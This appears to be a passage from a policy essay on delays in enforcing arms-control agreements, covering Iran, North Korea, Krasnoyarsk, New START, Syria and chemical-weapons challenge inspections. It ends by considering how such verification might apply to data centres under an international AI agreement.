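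Iran responded to the February vote by ending its cooperation under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the agency wider access. It had acted as if bound by the protocol since late 2003, although its parliament had never ratified it. As a result, inspectors could see less of the programme just as it was speeding up.

The Council first issued a statement, on 29 March, asking Iran to take the steps the Board required. On 6 June the five permanent members and Germany offered Iran help with modern reactors, guaranteed fuel supplies and better trade terms if it suspended enrichment. Iran asked for more time to reply. On 31 July the Council adopted Resolution 1696 by 14 votes to 1, which made suspension compulsory for the first time and gave Iran until 31 August. Qatar's ambassador voted against it, arguing that waiting a few more days would do no harm while war was under way in Lebanon,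 according to the United Nations' record of the meeting, *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006).

Missing the deadline had no automatic consequences. The resolution stated only that the Council intended to adopt "appropriate measures", so its members had to negotiate a second text from the beginning. The Council unanimously adopted that text, Resolution 1737, on 23 December, almost four months after the deadline.

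The Security Council had narrowed the sanctions to reach agreement. States had to stop supplying listed nuclear and missile technology and freeze the assets of named people and organisations, but they had only to report those people's travel, not prevent it. The speeches in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006) show that Russia and China had wanted limited measures. Russia's ambassador said that cooperation with Iran outside the restricted areas should continue, and China's called the sanctions "limited and reversible". Governments then had 60 days to report how they were carrying out the sanctions, so the practical effect came later still.

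The table sets each stage beside the progress of enrichment.

| Stage | Length | Who could slow it | What was under negotiation | Iran's enrichment programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to first visit, August 2002 to February 2003 | 6 months | Iran, as host | Access to Natanz and Arak | Over 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings installed in the pilot plant |
| First visit to full report, to November 2003 | Almost 9 months | Iran, through access and incomplete answers | Samples, records, then a suspension | First centrifuge fed with gas in June, ten-machine cascade in August, halt in November |
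| Full report to noncompliance finding, to September 2005 | 22½ months | The EU-3 and other Board members | A lasting limit on enrichment | No enrichment; work on centrifuge parts in 2004; Isfahan restarted in August 2005 |
| Finding to report to the Council, to February 2006 | 4½ months | Board members, especially Russia and China | A new suspension; enrichment in Russia | Centrifuge research resumed in January |
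| Report to Resolution 1696, to July 2006 | Almost 6 months | Permanent Council members; Iran, by delaying its reply | The six-power offer | First cascade of 164 machines, enriching to about 3.5 per cent in April |
| Resolution 1696 to first sanctions, to December 2006 | Almost 5 months | Russia and China | The scope of sanctions | Second cascade of 164 machines running from October |

### Whether the delay helped or hurt

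The Board had the facts in November 2003, but the Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006, three years and one month later. By then Iran was enriching uranium in two cascades with a total of 328 centrifuges, compared with ten machines under test when the inspectors were first investigating. The sanctions did not stop Iran, which was running almost 3,000 centrifuges by November 2007.

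Defenders of the talks can point to how far Iran fell behind its own timetable. In February 2003 Iran told the IAEA that it would install all of the roughly 1,000 centrifuges in its pilot plant by the end of that year, and that the commercial plant, with room for more than 50,000, would begin receiving machines in early 2005. The pilot plant was still at about a third of its planned size at the end of 2006, and the commercial plant received its first cascades in early 2007, two years late. Iran tested a ten-machine cascade in August 2003 and did not run one of that size again until February 2006.

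That comparison probably overstates what the suspensions achieved. New centrifuge programmes often run late, and the 2003 timetable may never have been realistic. The suspensions also left Iran free to work on other bottlenecks. Hassan Rouhani, its chief negotiator until 2005, later told an Iranian audience that technicians had been installing equipment at Isfahan while he talked to the Europeans in Tehran. When enrichment resumed, Iran needed only about three months to go from research on single machines to a working cascade of 164. The 26-month pause in enrichment therefore delayed the programme as a whole by less than 26 months.

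Still, reporting Iran to the Council earlier might well have led to a worse outcome. The Council needed more than ten months to agree on narrow sanctions in 2006, when Iran was openly enriching. In late 2003, with Iran cooperating and enrichment suspended, Russia and China would have had even less reason to support sanctions. Iran's reaction in February 2006 suggests that it would have responded to an earlier referral by restarting its centrifuges and restricting the inspectors. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its work on weapon design in the autumn of 2003, mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure. If they were right, exposure alone had a large effect before any formal finding.

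The criticism that enforcement was simply too slow is weakest for November 2003 to August 2005, when the Board delayed its finding on Iran's compliance but the centrifuges were idle. It is much stronger for the 16 months after Isfahan restarted. Iran had by then abandoned the deal that justified waiting, and the Board and the Security Council kept deferring decisions while Iran built its first cascades. A temporary halt to enrichment took effect within two months of the Board's demand, while sanctions took years, but the halt depended on Iran's consent and ended when Iran withdrew it.

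### The path since 2006

Further rounds of sanctions and years of talks led to the nuclear deal of July 2015, which limited Iran to about 5,000 operating centrifuges at Natanz and to enrichment of 3.67 per cent in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the following year. Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants in June 2025, UN sanctions returned that September through the deal's snapback clause, and a second war began in February 2026. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) describes a memorandum of June 2026 under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium. Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran’s nuclear program* (2026) reports that the two governments left the nuclear programme to two months of further talks. They were apparently still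 negotiating in November, though the evidence is a second-hand report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026). The inspectors now know less than they did in 2006. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) cites a confidential report in which the agency says it does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan in June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the June 2025 strikes and has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade.

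## Where the years go in a compliance dispute

American officials had firm evidence about Russia's missile by late 2011, and the IAEA had set out Iran's concealment in detail by November 2003. Most of the delay in both disputes came after that. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had foreseen the problem in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". Governments were then negotiating a nuclear test ban and arguing about how to detect secret tests, and Iklé thought they had given too little attention to how they would respond once they found a violation.

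### Why detection alone does not deter

A government that plans to cheat considers what will happen after it is caught. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, quotes Iklé's warning that detection will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Iklé expected little from world opinion, because the public forgets quickly. He also expected injured countries to hold back when their leaders cared more about another long-term policy than about a violation that had already succeeded.

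In his account, the injured country can respond militarily by restoring the position it would have had without the agreement, for instance by resuming its own tests, or it can go further and punish the violator by building up its forces until the violator is worse off than if it had complied. Ikle had already drawn this distinction in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the RAND Corporation.

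Suppose a violator gains G if nobody responds, and the chance of a response is p. If the response only restores the balance, the violator's expected gain is (1 − p) × G, which is above zero unless a response is certain. Iklé described the violator's bet as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If the response also imposes a loss P, the expected gain falls to (1 − p) × G − p × P, which becomes negative once p exceeds G ÷ (G + P). Delay helps the violator by prolonging the gain and making a response less likely, as governments change and attention moves on.

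### Evidence that is ambiguous or secret

Ambiguous evidence mainly slows assessment. That stage can be fast when the evidence is plain, as it was with the Krasnoyarsk radar. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country and face outward, so that they could not easily direct a nationwide missile defence. In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge new radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 600 miles inside the Soviet border according to *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, a newspaper explainer. The photographs showed the breach, and the White House published its accusation six months later, in January 1984. The public accusation over Russia's missile came more than two and a half years after Congress was briefed.

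Detection had been slower. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that the Soviet Union had been building the radar for several years while cloud and long northern nights hid it from satellites.

The evidence against North Korea was strong but incomplete, and North Korea controlled the missing part. It declared its nuclear material to the IAEA on 4 May 1992 and said it had separated a small quantity of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors began taking samples that summer and found that the plutonium did not match the waste. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, told the Security Council that the samples pointed to several operations and to undeclared plutonium, but could not show whether there were grams or kilograms of it (IAEA, 1993). Samples from two suspected waste sites might have settled the matter.

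Two agency officials visited one of the sites in September 1992. Their hosts told them the building had one storey, and the officials saw only military equipment. A third party later supplied satellite pictures, taken during construction, that showed a lower floor under the landscaping. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, which the agency had never demanded at an undeclared site. North Korea refused. On 1 April, 51 days after the request, the Board of Governors found North Korea in noncompliance and reported it to the Security Council. In Iran's case the Board took more than 22 months to reach a finding on facts it already had.

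Protecting intelligence sources also causes delay. It slows assessment, accusation and dispute alike, because a government that hides its best evidence can neither confront the accused with it nor use it to convince anyone else. Blix's staff showed the third party's pictures to the Board in a closed session, and the Board then endorsed the inspection request without a vote. Washington, by contrast, took years to name the 9M729 in public. The comparison makes the IAEA look somewhat better than it should, since a photograph of a building reveals less about how a government spies than an intercepted missile signal does.

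Others may not believe the evidence a government presents. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration failed to convince allies that the Soviet Union and its partners had used toxic "Yellow Rain" in Asia, and that the Clinton administration could not persuade critics that a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant it bombed had been making weapons. Many allies came to regard American evidence as unreliable. Roberts adds that some found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join sanctions.

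### Disputes over what the text forbids

In response to the Krasnoyarsk charge, Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space. According to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a classified American report of 1984 concluded that it could not do this. The Soviet government privately knew of the problem too. In a note of 24 December 1986, published in translation by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced the wrong way. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did not admit this publicly until 23 October 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reports that he told parliament the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters".

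For almost three of those years, at least, better evidence or a sharper legal argument could not have ended the dispute, because the officials making the Soviet case had colleagues who knew it was wrong. Prestige also prolonged the dispute. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, an ambassador says the Americans were determined to extract an admission and the Soviets were equally determined not to give one.

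Russia's refusal of inspections under New START also involved a dispute over the meaning of a treaty clause. Each side could make 18 on-site inspections a year, but the two governments halted them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an account in a law journal, reports that Washington gave notice of an inspection on 8 August 2022. The next day Moscow invoked a clause on temporary exemptions for all its facilities, arguing that Western travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. Washington answered that the clause covered particular problems at particular sites.

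A joint commission existed for such questions, but Russia called off its November session days beforehand and would not set a new date. *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) explains that the treaty required a meeting within 45 days of the date requested. In January 2023, less than six months after the refusal, the State Department found Russia in noncompliance on both counts. The disagreement over the exemption clause did not delay the finding, because Washington did not wait for Moscow to accept its reading. Disagreement over wording prolongs a dispute, but it delays a response only if the accusers choose to wait for it to end.

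### Allies, votes and vetoes

The need to persuade allies slows both accusation and decision. NATO governments took almost five years to state flatly that Russia had broken the INF Treaty. The delay was much shorter in early 2003, after North Korea had expelled the inspectors. CBS News reported that South Korea persuaded the IAEA to postpone a Board meeting from 3 to 12 February while Seoul tried diplomacy. Roberts says one reason coalitions form slowly is that a violation rarely threatens all parties equally. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's programme, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's.

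Consensus and veto apply at the decision stage, and North Korea's two referrals to the Security Council show how much depends on what the members want. After the first, in 1993, the Council took 40 days to pass a resolution, with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to a paper on a United Nations website. The resolution only called on North Korea to comply. In May 1994, a year later, North Korea hurriedly unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that kept inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history, so the delay had deprived them of evidence as well as time. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) records that the Board then suspended most technical assistance, and North Korea left the agency three days later.

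Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994 with the United States, North Korea froze its reactors and plutonium plant in exchange for two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and ended after the United States announced, in October 2002, that North Korea had acknowledged a secret programme to enrich uranium.

The Board made its second referral in a resolution on 12 February 2003 (IAEA, 2003). The Council first sent the matter to experts (UN News, *Security Council refers IAEA letter on DPR of Korea to experts first*). On 9 April, the day before North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, the members met behind closed doors and could not agree even on a statement. China and Russia feared that a statement would escalate the crisis and wanted direct American–North Korean talks, RFE/RL (2003) reported. The long freeze of the 1990s was a respectable precedent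 for such talks.

North Korea announced a nuclear test on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council unanimously imposed sanctions, including an arms embargo and asset freezes, according to UN News' *Security Council imposes sanctions on DPR Korea after its claimed nuclear test*. The Council had the same veto-holding members and legal powers when the case was referred to it in 2003, but these sanctions came three years and eight months later, after the test.

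### Reluctance to pay for a response

In 1985, a year after the charge over Krasnoyarsk, the Los Angeles Times observed that the Reagan administration had accused Moscow of violations and "done nothing" about them. The Pentagon wanted to offset the Soviet violations with American ones. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted old charges settled before any new agreement, and the State Department wanted clearer language in the next treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, a Pentagon-led study of "appropriate and proportionate responses" was still unfinished in September 1988, more than five years after the satellite photographed the radar. An official thought a major decision was unlikely so close to the presidential election.

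The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. That fits Iklé's prediction and much of the Krasnoyarsk story. But the process also gave the United States leverage, because Moscow wanted a new treaty on strategic weapons and Washington made the radar's removal a condition of it. The Soviet Union stopped construction in October 1987, according to the Soviet official cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*, and never finished the radar. Dismantling began in May 1990, the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reports. The patient approach worked in the sense that the violation never achieved its purpose, but Washington had time to be patient only because a radar of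 that size takes years to build.

States respond sooner when they have to give up little to do so. Two months after the New START finding, on 30 March 2023, the United States withheld the data on its nuclear forces that the treaty required it to send Russia. On 1 June it also stopped most notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas, according to the US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). Washington gave up little by taking these steps, and Moscow lost little because it had already suspended its participation. The steps did not bring the inspections back.

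### Syria in 2013

A binding decision can also come within weeks. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. On 14 September, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons. On 27 September, 37 days after the attack, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) adopted a schedule for destroying them, and the Security Council endorsed it within hours.

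Horner's *Plan Set to Rid Syria of Chemical Arms* describes how suddenly the plan came about. At the end of August the United States seemed about to bomb Syria. President Obama then asked Congress for authorisation, which he seemed unlikely to get. On 9 September a journalist asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether Syria could avoid an attack. Kerry said it could hand over all its chemical weapons within a week, but that it would not. His Russian counterpart, Sergei Lavrov, took up the idea at once.

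The diplomacy was quick, and the OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) set tight deadlines. Inspections had to begin by 1 October, and Syria had to destroy its production equipment by 1 November and everything else by mid-2014. If the director-general reported a delay, the Executive Council had to meet within 24 hours. The Council wrote that its decision "does not create any precedent".

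Most of the usual causes of delay were missing. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin within weeks. Russia, which had protected Syria in the Security Council, now preferred disarmament to American air strikes, and Syria consented. It is hard to say how much the threat of force contributed, given the doubts in Congress, but without it neither Russia nor Syria had an obvious reason to hurry. Syria did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention until September 2013, so the case began as a response to an attack, not as a treaty dispute. There were also warning signs before the 37 days began. On 27 March, the chair of the OPCW's council had voiced "deep concern" about possible chemical weapons use in Syria.

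Speed did not bring full compliance. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) reports that the OPCW and Syria's new authorities found a cache that the old government had never declared. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs by September 2026, the first such destruction since 2014.

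### Delay by rule and delay by choice

The table separates the time that rules required from the total.

| Case | Evidence to charge or finding | Charge or finding to the next marker | Waiting time set by rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | 6 months | 3 years 9 months to the halt in construction; 6 years 4 months to dismantling | None |
| North Korea, 1992–94 | About 9 months | 18½ months to the agreed freeze | One month for Blix's report to the Board |
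| North Korea, 2002–06 | 4 months | 3 years 8 months to sanctions | Three months' notice of treaty withdrawal, which did not bar the Council from acting |
| New START | Under 6 months | About 2 months to the first countermeasure | Up to 45 days for a commission meeting |
| Syria | 9 days from the attack to the public US assessment | 4 weeks to the binding decision | None |

The rules caused delays of only weeks or months, even counting the six months' notice required to leave the INF Treaty. The accused states added time by refusing access, cancelling meetings and giving false accounts. But the longest delays came from governments that could have acted and chose to wait, sometimes for good reasons.

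Procedure still matters, because weak rules make it easy to wait. The ABM Treaty set no deadline for the United States to choose a response, and no rule required the Security Council to vote on North Korea in 2003. A veto is partly a matter of procedure and partly a political choice, since the UN Charter provides it but a government decides whether to threaten or use it.

### What a few famous cases cannot show

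These disputes are famous partly because they dragged on. Disputes that are settled quietly get little press coverage, and violations that nobody detected or that fear of detection prevented get none. Blix told the Security Council that inconsistencies in a country's first nuclear declaration are common and that inspectors normally clear them up. The Carter administration said in 1979 that, for every activity Washington had questioned in the joint commission with the Soviet Union, either the Soviets had stopped it or later information had allayed the concern. Richard Perle, a Reagan official, countered that Carter's team had simply accepted the violations.

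These cases can't be used to estimate the average length of a compliance dispute or the probability that the next one will take years. They also don't show how much of the delay each cause accounted for, because several were usually at work at once. The United States was a leading accuser in all of them, and its opponent was often Moscow. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, a broader range of cases changes the lessons, and people often misunderstand the effects of violations. The cases do show that institutions can fail to respond to strong evidence for years, and that the same institutions can act in days.

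### Which causes would carry over to AI

Ambiguous evidence would probably be a bigger problem. Krasnoyarsk's fault was visible from orbit, but a data centre training a forbidden model can look much like one serving ordinary customers. Negotiators also want to leave civilian uses alone, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) finds this dilemma in almost all technology. Disputes over wording could also get worse, because the parties would argue about training runs that stay under a FLOP threshold but still defeat its purpose.

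Secrecy could be less of a problem if the evidence came from monitors the parties ran jointly, but a government would have strong reasons to conceal evidence from an employee or a hacked network. Fewer allies might need persuading in an agreement between the United States and China, although cutting off chips would require help from the few places that make them and their tools. The veto would be a bigger obstacle than in any of the cases above, because the United States and China could each veto UN sanctions against itself.

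Governments could be more or less willing to make sacrifices to enforce an AI agreement than they were in past arms control disputes. Officials excused slow responses to Krasnoyarsk and New START by saying that national security had not suffered, which would be hard to say about a violation that might give a lasting lead. But the Security Council acted firmly on North Korea only after a nuclear explosion. A developer could finish an AI model without any comparable public sign, so governments might have to make large sacrifices without such an event to unite them.

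Closer monitoring would seem to cure much of this, but it has a price of its own. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections which reveal cheating can also reveal military secrets. In their model, one state may arm secretly while another watches. With a given level of monitoring, the first state has no reason to cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch it. S is the benefit both sides gain by avoiding an arms race or war, which caps what the watching state can offer for compliance. W is what conflict would be worth to the cheating state once armed, V is what that state would get if the deal collapsed, k is the cost of arming, and δ, slightly below one, discounts the future. The left side is the reward the cheating state risks losing, and the right side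 is what it expects to gain.

The condition sets a minimum for τ. But the watched state will accept only limited openness, because it fears that the other side will exploit what it learns. If the minimum exceeds that limit, no agreement is possible. The minimum rises when arming is quick, which makes agreement on AI harder. The limit falls when inspectors could see other secrets too, and data centres may hold model weights, customers' data and military work. Counting chips should therefore be easier to negotiate than examining what they compute.

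A government may also obstruct inspectors because it fears what else they would expose, which makes its refusal ambiguous. Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet obstructed inspectors because it thought the United States would use their access to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Its refusals helped persuade others that it was hiding weapons. A government that shuts inspectors out of a data centre might likewise be hiding a forbidden training run or only protecting its trade secrets, and the other parties would have to decide which before they could respond.

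One result of the model is more hopeful. If monitoring did not weaken security, a deal would be possible even where one state could arm fast and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of cheating at once and respond as quickly as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing. An AI agreement might therefore be worth having even if enforcement could not stop a determined violator. However, this argument depends on a state inside an agreement responding no later than one outside it. Monitors in the model never raise a false alarm, so nobody disputes their evidence, and no government waits for allies, an election or a vote. In practice, a treaty can delay the response. The United States spent more than five years studying what to do about one radar, whereas rivals without a treaty simply keep building.

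## Short-notice and challenge inspections

Governments took years to decide what to do about Krasnoyarsk, North Korea and the 9M729. Other parts of arms control already take only hours or days, because several treaties set how soon inspectors can reach a site after giving notice.

### The clocks in the treaties

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors gave at least 16 hours' notice before landing at an agreed airport, called the point of entry. According to the inspection protocol, which NTI has published, they named the site they wanted to see between 4 and 24 hours after landing. Within an hour of being told the site, the host had to stop removing missiles, launchers and related equipment from it, and within nine hours it had to get the inspectors there. The inspection could last 24 hours, or 32 if the host agreed. NTI's *INF Treaty* gives the annual quotas, which come to 185 short-notice inspections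 for each side over 13 years. Inspectors could visit only sites on the treaty's lists, so they could not inspect a secret factory.

New START required 32 hours' notice for inspections. Of the 18 inspections allowed each year, ten took place at bases with deployed launchers, where inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

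The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA "complementary access", mainly to check that a state has declared all its nuclear material and activities. The agency must give 24 hours' notice, or only two hours for a building on a site where its inspectors are already working. If it still lacks the information it needs, it can ask for a special inspection, including at undeclared sites. The standard safeguards agreement sets no deadline for a special inspection, but it requires the agency to consult the state first and then inspect as promptly as possible.

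The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, would let a party request an inspection if it suspects a nuclear explosion. Inspectors would need to arrive quickly because aftershocks fade and radioactive gases decay. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires each state to choose points of entry from which inspectors can reach any inspection area within 24 hours.

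The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, grants the widest right of access. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive.

| Procedure | Clock | Where | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF short-notice inspection | 16 hours' notice; on site within 9 hours of the time for naming it | Listed missile sites | Nobody, within the quota |
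| New START inspection | 32 hours' notice | Declared bases and facilities | Nobody, within the quota |
| IAEA complementary access | 24 hours' notice, sometimes 2 | Declared sites and some other locations | Nobody |
| IAEA special inspection | No fixed deadline | Declared and undeclared sites | The state, after consultation; the Board can demand access |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | 12 hours' notice; access within 108 hours of landing | Any location | Nobody, unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it |
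| Test ban on-site inspection | Vote within 96 hours; arrival within 6 days of the request | An area of up to 1,000 square kilometres | At least 30 of 51 Executive Council members |

The voting rules affect speed as much as the notice periods do. A test ban inspection would need 30 votes in favour, so abstentions would help the accused government. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, abstentions help the accuser because an inspection goes ahead unless enough Council members vote against it. The inspection also goes ahead if the Council does not meet in time.

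### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

In May 2002, 28 experts from eight countries met in Washington to work through a challenge inspection of a fictional country. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) contains the scenario and a summary of their discussion. In the scenario, the United States suspects that a state-owned complex of about 50 buildings is making chemical weapons. The table compares the scenario's timing with the deadlines in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* and *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*.

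| Time since the request | Event | Limit in the convention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The United States delivers its request to the OPCW's director-general and Executive Council | The director-general must acknowledge it within an hour |
| 5 hours | The Council meets and lacks the votes to stop the inspection | 12 hours from the request |
| 20 hours | The director-general notifies the accused state | At least 12 hours before the inspectors land |
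| 33 hours | Four inspectors land | As soon as possible |
| 49 hours | The host proposes a larger perimeter around the site | 24 hours after landing |
| 66 hours | All 30 inspectors reach the site | 36 hours after landing |
| 141 hours | The inspectors go in | 108 hours after landing |
| 225 hours | The inspection ends | 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
| About 39 days | The inspectors submit the final report, if they take all the time allowed | 30 days after the inspection ends |

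The Council can stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. Stopping one took 31 votes on the 41-member Council, and workshop participants thought that extremely unlikely to happen.

The host in the scenario causes long delays without openly defying the convention. Commercial flights have few free seats, so the team arrives on four planes over two days, and the host keeps the first four inspectors near the airport until everyone else has landed. Once the team reaches the complex, the host makes it wait outside for another 75 hours, citing the 108-hour limit. The convention requires access "as soon as possible", but the US Defense Department, like the host, treated the full 108 hours as a right.

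Meanwhile, things can leave the site. Starting 12 hours after the inspectors land, the host must record every vehicle that drives out. Tucker reports that the OPCW considered this safeguard "utterly lacking in credibility". The inspectors take over when they reach the site, and they may check departing trucks. They are not allowed to search people or private cars leaving the site, so an employee could carry away documents in a bag.

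Once the inspectors are inside the site, they and the host negotiate what they may see, a procedure called managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict what a chemical analysis reveals. It may also limit the inspectors to a random selection of buildings or rooms. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides is unrelated to the accusation. It must not use these rights to conceal a violation, but the inspectors have no sure way of telling when it does.

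In the scenario, the host sends its workers home and opens five of the fifteen rooms in a research laboratory, chosen at random. It keeps the inspectors out of what looks like a high-security area and refuses samples from drums that seem to hold chemical waste. It offers samples of treated waste water instead, and the tests find nothing. The inspectors go home with unresolved questions, and the host's deputy foreign minister calls the inspection abusive and demands compensation.

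### From the site to a decision

The inspectors in this scenario enter the complex about six days after the request and could take until day 39 to report. The Executive Council must review the report as soon as it arrives and consider whether the accused state broke the rules, but the convention sets no deadline for the Council's conclusion or for any response that follows.

The other treaties also give inspectors quick access without ensuring a quick decision about what they find. The IAEA can enter a building with a day's notice, but its Board took almost two years to rule on Iran. INF inspectors could reach a missile base within hours of naming it, but no rule required either government to decide what the inspectors' findings meant.

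Access also depends on the host. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, and the IAEA could not force its way in. But the refusal gave the Board a reason to send the case to the Security Council within two months. An inspection deadline can therefore speed up a dispute even when the inspectors never arrive, provided that the other parties take a refusal seriously.

### Why no state has asked for a challenge inspection

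No state requested a challenge inspection between the convention's entry into force in 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Yet states suspected many violations during that period. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. More recently, in *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the British representative Chris Rampling said that Ukraine had reported more than 10,000 breaches amid Russian violations there. At the next session, the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* raised reports of chemical weapons use in Sudan and asked Sudan's government to publish its own investigation. The OPCW's director-general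 told the Council in October 2025 that its staff cannot initiate any investigation (OPCW (2025)), so they cannot investigate a suspected violation until a government requests it.

The 2002 workshop discussed several reasons not to request an inspection. A government would have to give the Council some grounds for its suspicion, and whatever it disclosed would probably leak. The accused might retaliate by demanding an inspection of its own. Many countries would take a request without prior private talks as an insult, but such talks would give a violator time to clear the site. An inspection that found nothing would help the accused. If the Council finds that the accuser abused the procedure, it can also consider charging the accuser for part of the cost.

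The longer states go without requesting a challenge inspection, the bigger an event the first request becomes. The experts thought one or two a year would be healthy, but acknowledged that nobody could call the procedure normal after five years of disuse. By contrast, inspections under the INF Treaty and New START did not amount to accusations, because each side had a yearly quota.

A law journal article, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), argues that the United States and its partners should have requested one after the chemical attack on Douma on 7 April 2018. Instead, they launched airstrikes a week later. Under the workshop's timetable, a request made on the day of the attack would have put inspectors inside a suspected site about a day before the strikes, and the final report would have been due in mid-May. A government that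 wanted to respond within a week would have had to act before the inspectors finished.

States have asked the OPCW for other kinds of help. Over the past decade it has carried out special missions in Syria, Ukraine, Germany, the United Kingdom, Iraq and Malaysia, mostly under improvised arrangements. The OPCW reports that, by May 2025, 49 of its 193 members had not arranged the two-year visas that inspectors are supposed to have, and 51 had not designated a point of entry. Gaps like these could make a team miss its deadline even if the accused state did nothing to obstruct it.

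Nobody has used the procedure, but that does not prove it failed. Its designers intended it partly as a deterrent, and no one can know how many secret factories it discouraged governments from building. But it deters only if governments believe that someone would request an inspection, and that belief must weaken when governments make thousands of accusations without ever requesting one.

### What inspectors could establish at a data centre

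If an AI agreement copied the chemical weapons procedure, a government suspected of a forbidden training run would have at least 12 hours before the inspectors landed and up to 108 more before they entered the data centre, about five days in all.

The inspected government could do little about the hardware during the notice period. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips fills 12,500 eight-chip servers, and a convoy carrying them away would be hard to hide from satellites or inspectors at the gate. The inspectors could count the chips, identify their type, check how they are cabled together and compare the results with the government's declarations. If the agreement banned undeclared chips, a count might be enough to prove a violation.

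Proving that the chips had carried out a particular training run would be much harder. The evidence would be in logs, code and saved copies of the weights, and the operator could delete or encrypt all of it and start a permitted job on the same machines. Before doing so, it could copy the model to another site. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in about 27 minutes. The INF rule that froze missiles in place within an hour has no good equivalent here, because the operator can send a copy of the model elsewhere while the original stays in place. An agreement could oblige the host to disconnect the site and preserve its records on receiving notice, but nobody from outside would be there to check that it did.

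Deleting data may itself leave traces. Workshop participants thought chemical inspectors might find a pattern of discrepancies that strongly suggested a violation, but did not expect them to find filled munitions. In a data centre, logs might be missing, and the electricity supplier's records might show months of heavy use by machines the operator described as idle. This evidence would justify suspicion, but the operator would have other explanations, and the dispute would continue.

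Managed access would hinder an AI inspection more than a chemical one. The chemical weapons rules let the host log off its computers. A chemical inspector can often work around a covered screen, but an AI inspector would need to know what the computers were doing. Expertise is another problem. In 2002 the OPCW did not recruit computer forensics specialists, and its inspectors could examine hard disks only as far as their own skills allowed.

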